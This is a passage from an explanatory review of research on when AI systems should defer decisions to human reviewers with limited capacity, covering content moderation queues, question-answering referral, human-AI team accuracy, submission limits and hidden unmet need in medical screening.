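They also assume that reviewers are always right, so an additional review can never do harm. But if the model's scores are accurate, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time makes things worse on any case where the model is more than 90% sure. Reviewers' accuracy may also fall as their workload grows. Suppose the model has a score of 0.5 on 100 cases and 0.8 on another 100, and that reviewers get 95% right if they see 100 cases but only 80% if they see 200. Reviewing only the uncertain half gives 175 correct decisions, while reviewing everything gives 160. The review budget should therefore be based on how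 many cases people can judge well in a day, which may be fewer than they can get through.

### Referring fewer cases as the queue grows

Lykouris and Weng study social media, where the shortage of human reviewers is extreme. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds, and Lykouris and Weng give two reasons why these waste reviewers' time.

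The average harm of a type of post is a poor guide to the value of reviewing it. Suppose posts of one type are equally likely to do 0.5 units of harm or 0.5 units of good. Their average is zero, which makes them borderline. Without review, the platform will be wrong about half of them and lose 0.5 units each time, or 0.25 units per post overall. Suppose that in another type, 90% of posts do 2 units of good and 10% do 10 units of harm. Their average is 0.8 units of good, so without review the platform would keep them all and lose 1 unit per post. Reviewing a post of the second type therefore prevents four times as much loss, even though the first type is closer to borderline.

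Fixed thresholds also don't account for how busy the reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, BACID, takes the expected loss from leaving the AI's decision in place and multiplies it by how long the post will stay visible. It sends the post for review if the result, suitably weighted, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. If the weighted results were 5 for borderline posts and 20 for riskier ones, BACID would stop sending borderline posts once five of them were waiting, and riskier posts once 20 of them were. The queue's length serves as a running estimate of the shadow price, so nobody has to forecast next week's posts or staffing.

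The guarantee compares BACID with a benchmark that has the same reviewers but never keeps an admitted post waiting. If there are *K* types of post and posts stay up for at most *ℓ* periods, BACID's average loss exceeds the benchmark's by at most a constant times √(*Kℓ*). A policy that uses only the AI or sends every post to people can lose an amount proportional to *ℓ*. If posts stayed up 100 times longer, the loss from either policy could grow a hundredfold, while the bound on BACID's excess loss would grow tenfold.

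So BACID wastes little of the reviewers' time when posts are long-lived. But when there are few reviewers, it may still let through a lot of harm, because the benchmark does too. The bound's constants also make it useless for deciding how many people to hire.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that answer questions and can refer them to an expert. It compares the expected cost of a wrong answer with the full cost of a referral, including the delay to later questions. The best policy is to refer an answer when its chance of being right is below a threshold that falls as the queue grows. With the costs in the paper's main experiment, this policy would never refer an answer with more than a 69% chance of being right, even if the expert were idle.

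Their algorithm must learn how reliable the model is while the queue is running. The added loss from learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so the added loss per question shrinks towards zero. They measure this loss against the best policy facing the same queue, whereas posts never wait in Lykouris and Weng's benchmark.

The experiments show why the learning is needed. The team had a model answer each question 20 times and measured its confidence by how much the answers agreed. On medical exam questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. A policy that trusted agreement without correcting it had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss on these questions as the best learning version. On mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative, it did nearly as well as the team's basic algorithm. Saketos and colleagues, like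 Lykouris and Weng, assume that the human is always right. That assumption is least safe when the queue is long and people are hurrying.

### Whether the most accurate model is the best partner

All these methods try to use people's time well. An older line of research asks which model helps a person most on a single case. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues considered a person who either accepts the model's answer or solves the problem alone. Let *a* be the person's accuracy, *λ* the cost of their effort and *β* the penalty for a mistake, with a correct answer worth 1. The person should accept the model's answer when its confidence is at least

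*a* − *λ* ÷ (1 + *β*).

For a person who never errs, with *λ* at 0.5 and *β* at 1, this threshold is 75%. Improving the model on cases where its confidence stays below 75% doesn't help, because the person ignores its answers there. A model that is worse on those cases but gives more correct answers with confidence above 75% would save more work.

Bansal and colleagues trained models directly for this combined result. On data they designed to show the effect, a simple model's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, while the measured value of the team's decisions rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On real data about loans, reoffending and hospital deaths, that value fell in all eight tests, even though the quantity the training was meant to raise went up in most of them. The training objective was itself a poor proxy for the value of the team's decisions. No people took part in the tests. The paper shows that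 the most accurate model need not be the best partner, but it does not show how to train a better one.

Later work has a more practical suggestion, which is to look at how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give a formula for the accuracy of a person who follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right. Take a person who is right 70% of the time, and two models:

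| | Model with better confidence | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 70% | 75% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 92% | 64% |
| Accuracy with the person | 84% | 77% |
| Cases the person must decide, per 100 | 36 | 27 |

The less accurate model is the better partner, but it takes up a third more of the person's time, and the usual comparison leaves this out. In this example, it is still the better partner if the person can decide only 27 cases per 100 with either model, and the pair still reaches about 83% accuracy. The formula assumes that people weigh confidence perfectly, but Li and Steyvers also tested real people. In their experiment, 110 people judged which colour of moving dot was most common, and better-separated confidence helped them.

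Studies of real behaviour suggest that a better model can also do harm by making people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and chose worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites another user study in which improving the model made the team perform worse.

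People may also ignore good advice. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, assume that people trust a model less when it contradicts them on cases they feel sure about, and then disregard it on cases where they need help. They therefore switch between a model that agrees with people where they are confident and one that is accurate where they are unsure. On a benchmark built from records of human accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over the standard model and 6% over one trained for the team. But the test calculated people's trust from the researchers' own formula. Such a system would also confirm some of people's confident mistakes to keep their trust, which would be hard to defend in a clinic.

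None of these studies includes a queue. A hospital choosing between models should therefore also measure how long specialists spend on each flagged case and how many correct decisions the team makes in a day.

### Limiting what people submit

If the number of cases keeps growing, better assignment may not be enough. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) argues for limiting what reaches the reviewers. One of his examples is an agency that approves applications. If AI helps people file three times as many applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half (3 × ½ = 1.5). To keep them level, the error rate would have to fall to a third of its original level.

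The arithmetic is right, but it counts only the harm. Suppose the agency used to make 1,000 approvals, 20 of them harmful, and now makes 3,000, 30 of them harmful. Its sound approvals have also risen from 980 to 2,970, so the change is for the worse only if a harmful approval does at least about 200 times as much damage as a sound one does good. That could be true of drugs or dams. Naito replies that where errors do great damage, the absolute number of serious failures is what matters, which is reasonable if the additional applications bring little benefit.

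His main argument is about reviewers' time. The load is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each needs. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load will eventually exceed capacity. If the load grew 30% a year and the number of reviewers were otherwise fixed, doubling that number once would delay that point by 2.6 years. Cutting the load once by 44%, the size of the cut in readings in the Swedish breast-screening trial, would delay it by 2.2 years.

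Naito assumes that human review can grow, but too slowly to keep up with the load. That assumption deserves more doubt than he gives it. By his own proof, the load never overtakes capacity if both grow at the same percentage rate. He thinks AI tools can give reviewers only limited help, because an accountable person must still check what the AI has checked. But that person might need to check only a sample or a machine-verified summary, and reviewers' tools could improve as quickly as the tools that write submissions. The load also can't grow by 30% a year forever, because people will stop filing applications that are no longer worth the effort.

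Naito excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because a hospital controls its caseload. This exclusion is fair for screening but not for health apps, whose makers can send a clinic patients it didn't invite. The argument fits reports of software flaws better, since anyone can send them and maintainers' available time grows slowly.

He proposes scoring submissions by features that software can count, such as pages and claims, and capping the hours spent on review. People who exceed their allowance would have to give up some of their own time, for example by waiting at an office that checks their identity. He gives this example only to show that such a rule is possible. The preprint server arXiv has had a simpler limit since October 2026, allowing each person two submissions a month.

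In Naito's simulations, the full scheme delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. Most of that advantage disappears if people learn to get round the scoring within about six years. Because the parameters are assumptions, these figures matter less than the finding that a plain limit per person holds up best. The weakness of such a limit is that it ignores content by design. A limit of two reports a month would hold back a researcher's third report even if that report described the worst flaw of the year.

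### Whether a model that respects capacity hides unmet need

Every method that fits referrals to capacity can be criticised for hiding unmet need. If developers trained a model to give high scores only to the 500 people a clinic can see, everyone else would score low, including people who would have benefited from an appointment. Managers would see a manageable queue and have little reason to ask for more staff, as with a high cut-off in bowel screening.

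The problem can also grow over time, because only referred cases get a confirmed answer. Saketos and colleagues found that a version of their algorithm that relied on simple averages could stop referring a class of answers after early ones happened to be correct, and leave many errors undetected. In a hospital, doctors would find no disease in a group they never examined, and a model trained on those records would score the group even lower.

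The usual reply is that the system can report the cases it holds back. With the values from the last section, a clinic with spare slots refers people whose risk is above 4.8%, and a full one refers people above 9.5%. If 600 people fall between the two thresholds and their average risk is 7%, about 42 of them have the disease. The clinic can publish that figure and the number of appointments needed to find each case, which is roughly 14.

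This works only if the system still has accurate scores for the people it turns away. DeCCaF keeps those scores because it applies capacity limits after making its predictions. A classifier trained jointly with its deferral rule may lack them, because joint training can leave it inaccurate on whole classes of cases. This risk is a better reason to separate prediction from assignment than the risk of staff being away. A hospital that benefits from training a model for the top of its list can run a second, ordinary model to count the people left out.

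The scores below the threshold also need checking. Lykouris and Weng reserve at most one place in the queue at a time for a post whose review would mainly improve the model. Saketos and colleagues assume that the model is unreliable on any class of answers with little evidence, so some of those answers still go to the expert. A clinic that referred 60 of its 600 at random would expect to find about four cases but could easily find anywhere from one to eight, so it would have to pool results over several years or with other clinics.

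Publishing the number held back doesn't oblige anyone to pay for more specialists. But Naito's defence of explicit limits still applies, because an overloaded service rations care anyway, and people can challenge a stated rule more easily than a decline in the attention each case gets. The 600 people should also be told about the limit. A letter that says only "negative" misleads someone with a 7% risk whom the clinic would have seen in a quieter year. The letter could easily include when to come back and which symptoms shouldn't wait.
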